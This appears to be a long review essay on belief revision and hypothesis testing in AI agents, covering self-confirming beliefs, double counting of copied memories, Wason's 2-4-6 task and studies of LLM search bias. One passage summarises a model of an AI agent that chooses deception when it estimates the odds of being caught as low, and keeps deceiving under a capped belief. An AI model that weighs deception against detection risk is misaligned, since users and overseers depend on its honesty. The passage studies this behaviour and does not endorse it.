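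The agent's mistake will last because it is an underestimate. If the agent had wrongly believed that B worked 95% of the time when the true figure was 30%, it would have used B and discovered the error. An agent that always takes the option it thinks best tends to correct its overestimates and keep its underestimates.

Experimenting can be worthwhile even by the agent's own estimates, provided it admits some doubt. Suppose it gives an 80% probability to B working 30% of the time and a 20% probability to B working 90% of the time. Its expected success rate with B is 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 42%, so for a single download it should choose A. One success with B would raise the expected rate to 56%, and two in a row to 72%, which is better than A. The agent could try B once, try it again if the first attempt works, and switch if both do. On average, this plan loses about 0.2 successful downloads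 during the trial and gains 0.027 for every later download. It is therefore worthwhile if at least eight more downloads will follow, but an agent that judges each step separately would never try it.

Trying everything does not always help, because the agent may be considering the wrong set of explanations. Esponda and Pouzo (2014), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, extended the theory to such agents. In their framework, an agent has a set of possible accounts of how its actions lead to results, and the true account may not be among them. A Berk-Nash equilibrium meets two conditions:

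1. The agent's behaviour is optimal given its belief.
2. The belief gives weight only to the accounts that best fit the results of that behaviour. The measure of fit is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average logarithm of the ratio between the true probability of a result and the probability that the account gives it. The average is weighted by how often the agent takes each action.

Actions the agent never takes have no weight, so under the second condition only the agent's original set of accounts limits its beliefs about them. If that set contains the true account, but the results can't distinguish it from some of the alternatives, the equilibrium is self-confirming.

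Esponda and Pouzo's example of an instructor shows how a false belief can survive even when the agent takes every available action. A student gives two independent performances, and the instructor praises or criticises the first, which has no effect on the second. The instructor believes that the second performance equals the first plus an effect of praise or criticism plus noise. Suppose the instructor criticises every below-average performance and praises every above-average one. Criticised students then improve by 0.8 standard deviations on average, because their first performances averaged that far below the mean and their second performances average at the mean. Praised students decline by the same amount on average. The instructor concludes that criticism works and praise does harm.

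The instructor then starts to criticise good performances too, which changes the data but does not reveal the mistake. In the model, only a penalty for undeserved feedback limits this. If the penalty is two points for each standard deviation between the performance and the average, the instructor settles into criticising every performance less than 0.88 standard deviations above the mean, which is 81% of them. A coding agent that restarts a service whenever it responds slowly could make the same mistake, because a faster response usually follows an unusually slow one. It would need to skip the restart after some slow responses and compare the results.

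*Epistemic Traps* (Xu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) applies this framework to an AI agent that chooses between honesty and deception. Say successful deception is worth 10 points to the agent, honesty 4, and getting caught −10. Deception is the better choice only if the probability of getting caught is below (10 − 4) / (10 + 10) = 30%. Suppose the true probability is 50%. An agent that expects 60% stays honest and never learns the true figure, so its honesty depends on an estimate it has not tested. An agent that expects 10% but can learn will try deception, discover the risk and stop. But an agent whose model of the world allows no estimate above 20% will settle on 20% and keep deceiving, no matter how often it gets caught.

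That last result depends on a fixed limit to what the agent can believe, and it is unclear whether language models have such limits. An agent with a record of its past attempts could count how often it was caught.

### Actions that make the belief true

A belief can also lead to behaviour that makes it come true. The sociologist Robert K. Merton gave the classic example in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948). Depositors hear a false rumour that a sound bank is about to fail, they rush to withdraw their money, and the bank fails. A depositor who takes the failure as proof that the bank was unsound all along is wrong, even though the failure is real and nobody has misread it.

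Suppose an agent schedules computing jobs and sets a shorter time limit for those it expects to fail. It thinks there is a 20% probability that one team's jobs contain a fault. The time limit changes what a failure means:

| Time limit | Failure rate if faulty | Failure rate if sound | Likelihood ratio of a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 60% | 10% | 6 |
| Short | 90% | 80% | 1.125 |

The agent imposes the short limit and sees three failures. If it uses the ratio for the normal limit, it multiplies the odds by 6³ = 216 and becomes 98% confident that the jobs are faulty. If it accounts for the short limit it imposed, it multiplies the odds by 1.125³, or about 1.4, and becomes only 26% confident. To learn more, it could give some of the suspect jobs the normal limit.

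Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues developed a general theory of such effects in *Performative Prediction* (2020). A prediction is performative if making it influences the outcome. They call a predictive model stable if it is the best model for the data that its own use produces. They prove that repeatedly retraining a model on the latest data leads to a stable one under certain conditions, chiefly that the predictions affect the data only weakly. A stable model is not necessarily the best one available, because using a different model could produce data which that model predicts more accurately.

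For example, suppose the scheduling agent forecasts what share of all jobs will fail and sets time limits based on that forecast, which makes the actual share 10% plus 0.6 times the forecast. A forecast of 50% produces 40% failures. If the agent then forecasts 40%, 34% of jobs fail. If it keeps using each result as its next forecast, both figures settle at 25%, and the agent appears perfectly calibrated. But if it had forecast no failures, only 10% of jobs would have failed, and its average squared error would have been 0.10 instead of 0.19. The agent cannot discover this by comparing forecasts with results, because it never sees what would have happened under a different forecast.

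The effect can combine with misreading the evidence. Rabin and Schrag mention counsellors who hear in advance that someone is combative. This may affect how they conduct the interview and how they interpret the person's behaviour, so they may come away convinced even if the person is no more combative than average.

### One observation counted several times

Suppose a timeout favours "network problem" by 3 to 1. The agent writes "network problem" in its notes, repeats it in a summary, saves it to long-term memory and passes it to a sub-agent, which includes it in a report. If the agent later treats these four entries as four separate observations, it multiplies the odds by 3⁴ = 81. Starting from 50%, it becomes 98.8% confident, when the evidence justifies only 75%. The original reading may have been reasonable, but the agent stored it as a fact and later counted it as new evidence.

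*Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models* (2026) distinguishes the number of records from the number of independent origins behind them. The number of origins depends on the claim, since two articles may share a measurement that bears on one question and have separate evidence on another. If the same words could have come from one origin or from two, no method can always determine which from the text alone.

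*Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026) shows that some language models treat copies of a report as additional evidence. The models judged false claims about invented people, answering true, false or unsure. The model phi4 answered "true" 33% of the time after one report and 96% after three identical copies. For Gemini Pro, the figure rose from 11% to 59%, and it reached 100% when the three reports differed in wording. An agent that paraphrases its own conclusion in several files may therefore find it more convincing than if it had copied it exactly, even though different wording doesn't make the reports independent.

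*Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) measured the effect against exact answers. Models estimated the probability of a hidden fact from two sources that each made three reports. Every report was 65% reliable, but the degree to which a source's reports shared errors varied, and the prompt stated it. Three agreeing reports from one source should have counted as three if they were independent, as 1.7 or 1.3 if they shared some errors, and as one if the source only repeated itself.

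When the source only repeated itself, Claude Haiku 5.5 gave the three reports a weight of 2.9. Two older open models gave them 3.4 and 5.5, so both valued three copies above three independent reports. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol gave almost exactly the right answer throughout. A capable model can therefore avoid double counting when it is told how its evidence is connected, but working agents seldom have that information in numbers. In a follow-up test where the prompt described the dependence only in words, Opus matched the exact answer in 32% of cases and Sol in 44%.

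Telling a model to count each source once is not a safe remedy either. When Shao and colleagues instructed models to use only the earliest report from each source, Haiku's answers improved if the later reports were copies but got worse if they were independent. Opus and Sol followed the instruction precisely, which increased their expected error by about a third when the reports were independent. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (2026) found that models checking medical claims could recognise that several publications came from the same clinical trial and still give them too much credit.

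In *MemDoctor* (2026), researchers planted errors in the memory of an agent that handles text and images. Distorted facts raised its failure rate by 43 percentage points, and 97% of the wrong answers cited the distorted record. The increase was 68 points when the agent had no other evidence, but only 10 points when other records or the original images still supported the right answer. Keeping the original observation alongside the agent's interpretation of it therefore gave the agent a lot of protection. At the end of the dialogue, 80% of the distortions were still in memory.

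*KEEPER* (2026) uses the term self-consistency bias for false claims that survive as an agent repeatedly rewrites its memory. Checking memories before saving them is a limited safeguard. Liu and Zhao (2026), in *Memory Is a Derivation*, examined memories that agents had composed from past interactions. Nearly 60% of those that seemed unsupported by their own citations had support elsewhere in the history, but 17 to 21% remained unsupported after the wider search. Models acting as checkers accepted 59 to 89% of unsupported memories.

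False lessons can cause an agent to fail tasks it could otherwise do. *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (2026) looked at tasks that an agent solved in all three attempts without memory but failed with it. A language model compared the runs and judged that in 52% of these failures, the agent had followed something in its memory. In one case, the agent followed a rule contradicted by the run it came from, so checking that run could have corrected the rule.

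*More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) describes a longer loop called error reproduction. An agent draws a mistaken rule from past work and follows it on a new task. The record of that task then contains actions based on the rule, so the agent may draw the same rule from it again. Deleting the rule does not end the loop, since the records it influenced remain. The agent counts the same belief twice. It also fails to collect contrary evidence, because it has few records of what happens when it doesn't follow the rule.

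Wang and colleagues compared agents that saved their rules with agents that used each rule once and discarded it. Both kept records of past tasks. Success rates were as follows:

| Model | Type of task | Rules discarded | Rules saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-4-Scout | Household tasks in a text game | 54.7% | 26.7% |
| Llama-4-Scout | Online shopping | 46.3% | 34.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | Household tasks in a text game | 96.0% | 92.7% |
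| Qwen3-Coder-Next | Online shopping | 54.0% | 47.3% |

Saving rules did harm in all four comparisons, and far more to the weaker model. Error reproduction could explain this, but the harm could also come from agents applying saved rules to tasks they don't fit. The memory studies show that stored errors last and that agents act on them, but they don't measure how much an agent's confidence rises each time it retrieves its own conclusion. The best evidence for that step is still the experiments with copied reports.

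### When an agent should resist surprising evidence

An agent can still be right to doubt a surprising result. If 300 tests of a program have passed and one fails while someone is restarting the server, an agent should suspect the server before the program. A well-supported belief summarises earlier evidence, and an agent that abandoned it after every contrary result would discard that evidence.

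The philosopher Thomas Kelly defended a stronger version of this view in *Disagreement, Dogmatism, and Belief Polarization* (2008). He discusses a well-known experiment by Lord, Ross and Lepper, who gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty the same research to read. Each side became more confident in its original view. Kelly argues that people examine a study more closely when it challenges their view. If they find a real flaw or another explanation for the data, they have evidence that a less critical reader lacks, and they are right to give the study less weight. The two sides can end up further apart because each has found different flaws.

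Even if the weight people give to the flaws they find is justified, they also need to allow for flaws they didn't look for. Suppose there are ten studies on each side of a question, and three on each side have a serious flaw. Someone who checks only the opposing studies will count ten studies for their view and seven against it. If they remember that they checked only one side, they should expect about three flawed studies among those they didn't check, which makes the sides equal again. Similarly, an agent that debugs only its failing tests needs to allow for flaws in the tests that pass.

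Bayes' rule gives a more exact defence. Suppose an agent is 90% confident that its fix works when a testing service reports that it does not. There is an 80% probability that the service is in order, in which case its reports are right 90% of the time. Otherwise the service is broken and its reports are random. The table shows the probability of each combination before and after the report:

| Fix | Testing service | Before | After |
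|---|---|---|---|
| Works | In order | 72% | 29.5% |
| Works | Broken | 18% | 36.9% |
| Does not work | In order | 8% | 29.5% |
| Does not work | Broken | 2% | 4.1% |

The agent's trust in the service falls from 80% to 59%. Its belief about the fix justifies this drop, since with no opinion about the fix it would have had no reason to change its trust. The agent can also conclude that the report is probably wrong, because the fix still has a 66% chance of working, but its confidence in the fix has fallen by 24 points.

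After lowering its trust in the service to 59%, the agent might mistakenly weigh the same report again using the new figure, which would leave it 76% confident in the fix. That would count its belief twice, because the report's 4.6 to 1 ratio in favour of "does not work" already allows for the possibility that the service is broken. The lower trust is useful for judging the service's reports on other matters.

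An agent may justifiably use a belief to discount a piece of evidence, but if it then counts that evidence in the belief's favour, the belief is confirming itself. Doubt about a source can bring a contrary report's likelihood ratio closer to 1, where the report has no effect, but doubt alone cannot move the ratio past 1, where the report would support the belief. Rabin and Schrag make the same distinction for a teacher, who may grade an unclear exam answer partly on earlier impressions of the student but may not then treat the grade as new evidence of the student's ability.

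They also cite a story by the philosopher Karl Popper, who in 1919 described a child's case to the psychologist Alfred Adler. Adler had not seen the child, but he immediately explained the case with his own theory and justified his certainty by his "thousandfold experience". Popper replied that this experience had presumably now become "thousand-and-one-fold". He suspected that Adler had interpreted each earlier case in the same way and then counted it as another confirmation.

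Some evidence that seems to contradict a belief actually supports it. The message "connection refused" sounds like a network fault, but it usually means that a machine at the other end has answered, so it can be evidence that the network works. An agent may count it that way because the likelihood ratio depends on how networks operate and would be the same if the agent had suspected a network fault. If the ratio changes with the agent's opinion, the agent should not count the evidence as support.

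The test detects misreading and double counting, but an agent can pass it and still hold a self-confirming belief. The agent that always downloads from server A weighs every result correctly and remains wrong about server B. The scheduling agent can allow for its short time limits and still learn almost nothing about the jobs. Both agents can find their mistakes only by choosing actions whose results could count against their beliefs.

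## Which tests agents choose

Researchers often test whether agents choose such actions by giving them puzzles with a hidden rule. The experimenter knows the rule, so they can work out which tests would have exposed a wrong guess. The best-known of these puzzles comes from an experiment on students by the psychologist Peter Wason.

### Wason's 2-4-6 task

Wason (1960), in *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*, told 29 psychology students that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a simple rule relating three numbers. To find the rule, the students proposed other sets of three numbers and wrote down a reason for each. Wason told them whether each set fitted the rule, and asked them to announce a rule only when they felt highly confident. The rule was "numbers in increasing order", but 2, 4, 6 suggests narrower ones, such as "add two each time".

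One 19-year-old student's session went like this:

| Triples tested | Her reason | Answer | Rule she then announced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 10 12; 14 16 18; 20 22 24; 1 3 5 | Adding two; even numbers in order | Yes to all | Add two each time (wrong) |
| 2 6 10; 1 50 99 | The middle number is the average of the other two | Yes to both | The middle number is the average (wrong) |
| 3 10 17; 0 3 6 | The same number added each time | Yes to both | Neighbouring numbers differ by the same amount (wrong) |
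| 12 8 4 | The same number subtracted each time | No | Add the same number each time (wrong) |
| 1 4 9 | Any three numbers in order | Yes | Any three numbers in order (right) |

Her first four triples fitted "add two each time", so they were bound to fit the true rule as well. A "yes" was certain under either rule, so the likelihood ratio was 1, and four yeses gave her no more reason to prefer her guess to the true rule than she had at the start. The triple 1 4 9, the only one in the session with unequal steps, finally ruled out the narrower guesses.

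Only six students got the rule right on their first announcement. They had tested eight triples on average, while the 22 who began with a wrong rule had tested fewer than four. One student never announced a rule. Wason also compared the reasons each student wrote down with the triples they tested from then on, dividing the number of triples that conflicted with a reason by the number that agreed. This ratio averaged 1.79 for the successful six and 0.24 for the others. He concluded that very few intelligent young adults test their beliefs unprompted when a problem doesn't look scientific.

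### When it makes sense to test cases that fit

Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, objected to calling this behaviour confirmation bias. They called it a positive test strategy, which means testing cases that should have the property if the guess is right. Whether such tests can expose a mistake depends on how the guess relates to the true rule. In the table below, the guess is always "add two each time", and 2, 4, 6 fits every rule.

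| True rule | Compared with the guess | Testing a triple that fits the guess | Testing a triple that does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increasing numbers | Broader | 6 8 10: yes. The answer is always yes, so the guess survives. | 2 4 7: yes. The guess is wrong. |
| Consecutive even numbers | Narrower | 1 3 5: no. The guess is wrong. | 2 4 7: no. The answer is always no, so the guess survives. |
| Three even numbers | Overlapping | 1 3 5: no. The guess is wrong. | 4 6 2: yes. The guess is wrong. |

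Wason designed his task so that the obvious guesses would fall in the first row. If the true rule is narrower than the guess, a student who tests only triples outside the guess will never discover the mistake. In the session above, a positive test exposed a wrong rule. The student's third rule allowed both rising and falling sequences, so 12 8 4 fitted it, and the answer "no" ruled it out.

Advice to "seek disconfirmation" can therefore mean testing cases that the guess excludes, or testing the cases most likely to prove it wrong. In Wason's task these are the same cases, but often they are not. Klayman and Ha worked out when they differ. Let p be the share of all cases that have the property, and suppose the guess covers about the same share. Then

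chance that a case inside the guess refutes it = (1 − p) / p × chance that a case outside refutes it

In a hypothetical case, 100 of a server's 1,000 request types fail, and an agent guesses which 100 they are and gets 60 right. The guess wrongly includes 40 types and leaves out 40 that fail. Testing a type inside the guess has a 40% chance of finding a mistake, compared with 4.4% for one of the other 900. Positive tests, which check types inside the guess, are the better choice whenever fewer than half of the types fail, and Klayman and Ha argue that people mostly want to explain things that are fairly rare.

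Wason's rule also fits only a minority of cases, since about one triple in six is in increasing order. His students went wrong because their guesses covered far fewer triples than the rule did, which breaks the assumption that the guess and the rule are equal in size. An agent usually can't tell whether its guess is too broad or too narrow, but it can consider which error would matter more. Suppose a coding agent blames the payment service for a set of failures. If it may be blaming the service too often, it should test more calls to that service. If the fault may extend beyond the service, it should test code that never contacts it.

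### Language models on the same task

In *Failing to Falsify*, Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) gave a version of Wason's task to eleven models. This count includes three Qwen3 models twice, because they ran both with and without thinking mode, in which a model writes out its reasoning before answering. Each starting triple fitted four rules. For example, 89, 67, 2 fits "all prime", "contains a prime", "all positive" and "non-increasing". Pairing each of 20 triples with each of its four rules gave 80 test episodes. In each episode, the model alternated between guessing the rule and testing a triple, for up to 45 turns. It learned whether each triple fitted the rule but got no feedback on its guesses.

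The researchers used a second language model to translate each guess into a short program, then ran the program on the next triple. A test was compatible if the triple fitted the current guess and incompatible if it didn't. They divided the number of incompatible tests by the number of compatible ones, counting only tests up to the first correct guess. This method assumes that the stated guess is the model's actual hypothesis, which is roughly right. When the researchers reran Qwen3-8B from the same points, its new guess agreed with the original 82% of the time.

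A model succeeded if any of its guesses matched the rule, even if it later abandoned that guess. Success rates ranged from 6% to 78% across models and prompts. With the basic instructions, every model tried more compatible triples than incompatible ones, and the ratio of incompatible to compatible triples ranged from 0.14 to 0.72. Models and prompts with higher ratios tended to have higher success rates.

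Thinking mode doesn't follow this pattern. It raised success in all three Qwen3 models while the share of incompatible tests fell:

| Model | Success without thinking | Success with thinking | Ratio without thinking | Ratio with thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 6% | 21% | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Qwen3-14B | 23% | 34% | 0.72 | 0.19 |
| Qwen3-32B | 33% | 41% | 0.50 | 0.14 |

A model can therefore get better at finding rules without choosing more disconfirming tests, perhaps by learning more from each answer or thinking of better guesses. Jhaveri and colleagues also checked whether models succeeded only because they favoured the right rules from the start. They listed the candidate rules and told the models that all were equally likely. The ratio and success were still correlated, though only modestly (0.34, where 1 is perfect).

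Klayman and Ha's objection applies to the ratio too. Jhaveri and colleagues acknowledge this but reply that their hidden rules are generally broad. However, some of the test rules, such as "all cube numbers" and "all end with 1", are very narrow. A model that guesses "all odd" when the rule is "all end with 1" can discover its mistake by testing 3, 5, 7, which counts as a compatible test. The ratio is therefore a better sign of bias for broad rules than for narrow ones. *FALSIFYBENCH* (2026), another set of rule-discovery games for language models, focuses on guesses that are narrower than the rule, where only tests outside the guess can reveal the error.

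### Naming the other category

Jhaveri and colleagues tried two prompts that psychologists had developed for people. The Dual-Goal prompt changes the categories. Triples that fit the hidden rule are called DAX, and all others MED. The model has to state a rule for each, and the answer to a test is "DAX" or "MED" instead of "yes" or "no". The new labels add no information, since MED means "not DAX".

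Two sample runs show the difference. In both, the hidden rule is "all even" and the starting triple is 12, −36, −36. With the basic prompt, the model guesses that the second and third numbers must be equal. It tests 2 4 4 and 4 6 6, gets "yes" twice and keeps its guess. With the Dual-Goal prompt, it makes the same guess for DAX and adds that in MED triples the two numbers are not equal. It then tests 2 4 6, which fits its MED rule, and learns that the triple is DAX. Its next guess is "all even".

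An earlier experiment on people, described by Klayman and Ha, suggests why this helps. Participants who received "DAX" and "MED" as feedback did much better on Wason's task, even though they tested even fewer triples that they expected not to be DAX. They treated MED as a second hypothesis and looked for examples of it. A positive test of MED is also a negative test of DAX, so their usual strategy of looking for examples now tested both rules. People rarely explore a leftover category such as "does not fit", but they look for its members once it has its own name and rule.

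The other prompt, Think-in-Opposites, tells the model to pick a feature of an example and test a triple with the opposite feature. If the new triple still fits, the feature is probably irrelevant. Average success rates were as follows:

| Prompt | Six models with thinking | Five models without thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | 42% | 19% |
| Dual-Goal | 57% | 13% |
| Think-in-Opposites | 55% | 25% |

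Averaged over the two prompts, the thinking models' success rate rose from 42% to 56%. When models did not use thinking, Dual-Goal hurt their performance, and Qwen3-32B found only the rules it had guessed before testing anything.

Better tests may not account for the whole gain. Both prompts also led most of the thinking models to write longer reasoning, which could help by itself. With Think-in-Opposites, QwQ-32B's success rate rose from 50% to 59% although its ratio barely changed.

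Jhaveri and colleagues then fine-tuned Qwen3 models on tests that the same models had chosen under the Think-in-Opposites prompt, leaving the prompt out of the training examples. On new number rules, Qwen3-32B's success rate rose from 41% to 64% with only the basic prompt. They also checked whether the habit carried over to the Blicket test, a task from child psychology in which some objects switch on a machine. The agent places objects on the machine to learn which ones matter and whether switching it on takes any, all or exactly one of them. Success rose from 57% to 77% for Qwen3-32B, but only from 32% to 34% for Qwen3-8B, which could be chance.

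In mathematics the smaller model, Qwen3-8B, gained more. The researchers told each model when its answer was wrong and let it retry up to five times. Qwen3-8B eventually solved 60% of the problems in AIME 2025, a competition for school students, compared with 33% before fine-tuning. On a harder set its score rose from 30% to 40%. The gains for Qwen3-32B were small enough to be due to chance. The mathematics results are harder to interpret because the models didn't choose any evidence. The researchers also didn't give these problems to a model fine-tuned on tests chosen with the basic prompt, so the gain may come from another effect of the training.

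### Searching with a wrong hypothesis

In practice, agents more often gather evidence by searching documents than by proposing triples. In *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, Xiao and Yu (2026) tested ten models in synthetic worlds, each made up of 19 to 29 very short documents about invented people and events. The agent could search by keyword, which returned up to three titles with snippets, or open a document to read it in full.

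One question was who wrote the fictional Tannerholt Meridian Tables. Three first-hand records from the time supported the right author, and three later records named someone else. In one version the user only asked the question. In another the user also suggested the wrong author, admitted to being unsure and asked the agent to check. The agent could search or open a document eight times in total. Xiao and Yu compared the two versions in about 200 worlds for each model and recorded whether the agent retrieved any counter-evidence (a document supporting the right author), whether it opened any, and what it answered.

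| Model | Fall in accuracy (points) | Fall in retrieving counter-evidence | Fall in opening it | Gave the planted answer after opening it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.5 | 55.5 | 55.0 | 12% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42.0 | 41.0 | 42.5 | 0% |
| Qwen3-Next | 34.0 | 9.5 | 32.5 | 6% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 21.5 | 0.5 | 7.0 | 45% |
| GLM-5 | 21.2 | 0.0 | 1.5 | 25% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 15.2 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 18% |
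| Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5, Opus 5 | None detected | None detected | None detected | 0–1% |

OpenAI's two GPT-5.6 models mostly failed to retrieve the counter-evidence. It appeared in Luna's search results in 76% of worlds without the user's suggestion, but in only about 20% with it. Sol never gave the planted answer after opening a document that contradicted that answer. Qwen3-Next usually retrieved the counter-evidence but didn't open it. GLM-5 opened it about as often with the suggestion as without, but then still gave the planted answer a quarter of the time, compared with 1% without the suggestion. Some of MiniMax's errors have another cause, since even without the suggestion it gave the same wrong answer 23% of the time after opening counter-evidence. Xiao and Yu left the tenth model, Fable 5, out of this comparison because it returned too many empty answers.

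The retrieval failure resembles a positive test. The suggested name appeared in 79% of Luna's searches, up from 14%, and because the search tool matched keywords, those searches brought up documents containing the name. But including the name is a natural way to check the user's suggestion, and a search engine that matched meaning might have returned evidence on both sides. The experiment can't separate a preference for supporting evidence from this effect of wording.

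It also can't show that the hypothesis affected the agent because the agent believed it. The agent may have trusted the user or tried to please them. Correct suggestions generally improved accuracy, by up to 30.5 points, so giving weight to the user's opinion didn't always make agents less accurate.

Xiao and Yu then told six of the models to search explicitly for evidence against their leading hypothesis. The changes are relative to the results with the planted hypothesis and no such instruction:

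| Model | Change in opening counter-evidence (points) | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | +34.0 | +30.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +39.5 | +40.0 |
| Qwen3-Next | +22.5 | +23.0 |
| GLM-5 | +1.5 | +30.1 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | +7.0 | −10.5 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | +0.5 | −1.0 |

The instruction restored most of the lost accuracy in models that had failed to retrieve or open counter-evidence. MiniMax opened more counter-evidence but became less accurate. An instruction to read at least one source for each candidate had a similar effect on MiniMax, lowering its accuracy by 12.5 points. GLM-5 gained more accuracy than it had lost to the planted hypothesis while opening hardly any more counter-evidence, so the instruction must have changed how it used the documents. An audit that only counted how often an agent opens opposing sources would have rated MiniMax as improved and GLM-5 as unchanged.

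### Result order and dead ends

An agent's evidence can also depend on which result comes first. In another set of worlds, Xiao and Yu fixed the first page of results to hold one document supporting the right answer, one supporting a wrong answer and one irrelevant document, and swapped only the order of the first two. In nine models, putting the wrong document first made the agent more likely to give the wrong answer, by 7.6 to 66 points. For Fable 5, missing answers left even the direction of the effect uncertain. The effect was 26 points for Opus 5, which had done well with planted hypotheses. It never gave the wrong answer in the 58 worlds where it opened the document supporting the right one, but it did so in 43% of the others.

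When the prompt instead contained all the evidence, order had no detectable effect on nine of the ten models. This suggests that order matters more when agents have to search, but the two conditions also differed in how much evidence the agent saw. The prompt contained three documents supporting the right answer and two supporting the wrong one. A searching agent had only three actions, so it might see one of each and have no further evidence to decide between them. Many agents declined to answer, and GLM-5 did so 89% of the time. Favouring the top result can also be reasonable with an ordinary search engine, which tries to put the best result first.

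In the third experiment, agents took over from a history of unsuccessful work. For one question, they had to find which organisation the curator of an invented event had founded. The agent's context already held ten searches that had followed the event's organising committee without finding the answer. In a control condition, it held ten irrelevant searches of about the same length. Xiao and Yu recorded whether the agent ever switched to the productive route, which they counted as at least one of its own searches returning mostly documents from that route.

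Eight of the nine models tested switched less often after the dead end than after the irrelevant searches. For seven of them, the difference was between 3.6 and 17.4 points. The eighth, Qwen3-Next, switched in 87% of worlds after the irrelevant searches but only 23.5% after the dead end. A long context alone therefore doesn't explain the effect. People who are reluctant to abandon past work often feel responsible for it, but here, attributing the searches to a previous assistant rather than to the agent made no detectable difference. If the same holds for working agents, handing a task to a new agent along with the old search history won't remove the reluctance to switch.

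### What artificial tasks leave uncertain

In the number and document experiments, every triple either fits or doesn't, and every document has a known role. But a working agent often gets unreliable results, so it may be worth repeating a test that a program has passed once, in case the first pass was luck. Karim and Keon (2026), in *Explore or Confirm?*, studied when models repeat measurements in a simulated laboratory where every measurement was noisy and the budget was fixed. Three of five models used most of the budget to remeasure promising candidates instead of trying new ones. They did so less when given a list of untried candidates, which suggests that they had run short of ideas. At least one other model repeated too few measurements.

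Lack of skill can look like bias in other tasks too. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) scored the reasoning of ten agents planning experiments. Weaker agents often updated their beliefs well and could tell rival hypotheses apart, but were less reliable at turning those hypotheses into experiments and contrasting predictions. Stronger agents did well at every step. An agent that keeps testing cases that fit its guess may not know what else to test. If so, a method for constructing the opposite case would help more than a general instruction to doubt itself. Think-in-Opposites provides such a method, which may be partly why it works.

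It is also unclear how often real problems resemble Wason's. Nobody has measured how many of a coding agent's hypotheses are too narrow and how many are too broad, so the ideal ratio of incompatible to compatible tests is unknown. Jhaveri and colleagues used models from 2024 and 2025, and newer models are more capable. In Xiao and Yu's more recent study, GPT-5.6 Sol lost almost as much accuracy as the less capable GPT-5.6 Luna, so the results don't show that greater capability solves the problem.

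The largest gap concerns hypotheses that agents form themselves. Xiao and Yu tested such hypotheses by asking models to state an initial one before searching. They detected no loss of accuracy in any model, and GLM-5 improved by 9.5 points. However, the people and events were invented, so the models had no evidence for their first guess and little reason to keep it. In contrast, a coding agent usually suspects a network fault because of errors it has already seen, and it may have spent an hour acting on that suspicion.

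## Whether agents revise their beliefs after a result

Suppose the coding agent that blames the network does run a useful test. It opens the payment service's public status page, which needs no password, and the page loads at once. That would be unlikely if the network were at fault and likely if the password had expired. An hour later, the agent still tells the user that the network is to blame. Four different failures could lead to that report:

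| Failure | What the agent does with the result | What would reveal the failure |
|---|---|---|
| It misreads the result | It notes that "the connection came back for a moment" | Showing it the output without its earlier notes |
| It notices the result but doesn't act on it | It writes that the network seems fine, then blames the network in its report | Comparing its notes with its report |
| It never connects the result to its hypothesis | It sees the page load and moves on to the next command | Asking whether the result bears on the hypothesis |
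| It can't say what each hypothesis predicts | It compares the two explanations without working out that a network fault would have blocked the page | Giving it both predictions |

An agent may fail to revise a belief because it dismisses contrary evidence or because it doesn't recognize the evidence as contrary. Readers can't tell these failures apart from the final report alone, but they need different remedies. Telling an agent to take contrary evidence seriously won't help if it can't work out which evidence is contrary.

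### Ignored evidence in scientific tasks

In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026), Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues ran agents more than 25,000 times in eight scientific domains. Some tasks, such as running a molecular simulation, mainly required the agent to follow a procedure. Others, such as identifying unknown ions in a solution, required it to form and test hypotheses. The agents used GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 or the open model GPT-OSS-120B.

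To study the agents' reasoning, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 turn each run in a sample into a graph. The model labelled passages as hypotheses, tests, evidence, judgments or commitments, then drew arrows between them, for instance from a hypothesis to a test of it, or from evidence to a hypothesis it contradicted. A result counted as ignored if no arrow led from it to anything the agent later concluded. The researchers found that agents ignored evidence in 68% of the runs and never revised a hypothesis in 71%. Agents revised a hypothesis in response to a refutation in only 26%.

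The 68% is the share of runs with at least one ignored result, not the share of results that agents ignored. An agent with an independent 5% chance of ignoring each result would ignore at least one in 64% of runs with 20 results. Under the labelling rules, every tool output also counted as "evidence", even a list of files. This may be why the rate was highest, at 82%, in the procedural tasks, where many outputs only confirm that a step worked.

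Never revising a hypothesis is a fault only if the agent met a reason to revise it, and an agent whose first guess was right would also fall within the 71%. It is more informative to compare how often each model revised a hypothesis after a refutation with how often it left a contradiction unresolved:

| Model | Runs with ignored evidence | Runs with a revision after a refutation | Runs with an unresolved contradiction |
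|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81% | 41% | 23% |
| GPT-4o | 77% | 21% | 24% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 35% | 13% | 8% |

Claude had the most runs with ignored evidence, but it also revised its hypotheses most often and was the most successful model. It made more tool calls than the others, so it had more results that it could ignore. The figures for individual models are uncertain, since the paper's appendix elsewhere puts ignored evidence at 88% for both Claude and GPT-4o.

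The labels are also categories applied by a language model, one of the three under study. It was instructed to leave out any link it was unsure of, and it read each record in windows of 20 messages, so it could miss a result that an agent used much later. Both choices would increase the count of ignored evidence. Human experts agreed with 95.7% of the labels and links in a sample of 25 runs, but that figure doesn't cover links the model left out, which could make evidence look ignored when it wasn't.

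In one run, Claude had to identify a molecule and received a list of 20 candidates that included the right one. It wrote that it was looking back at the list and would focus on candidates with methyl ester groups, but then tried structures one by one without using the list to choose them. The labelling model recorded that Claude had ignored the list. Another labeller might have counted the remark as poor use of the list.

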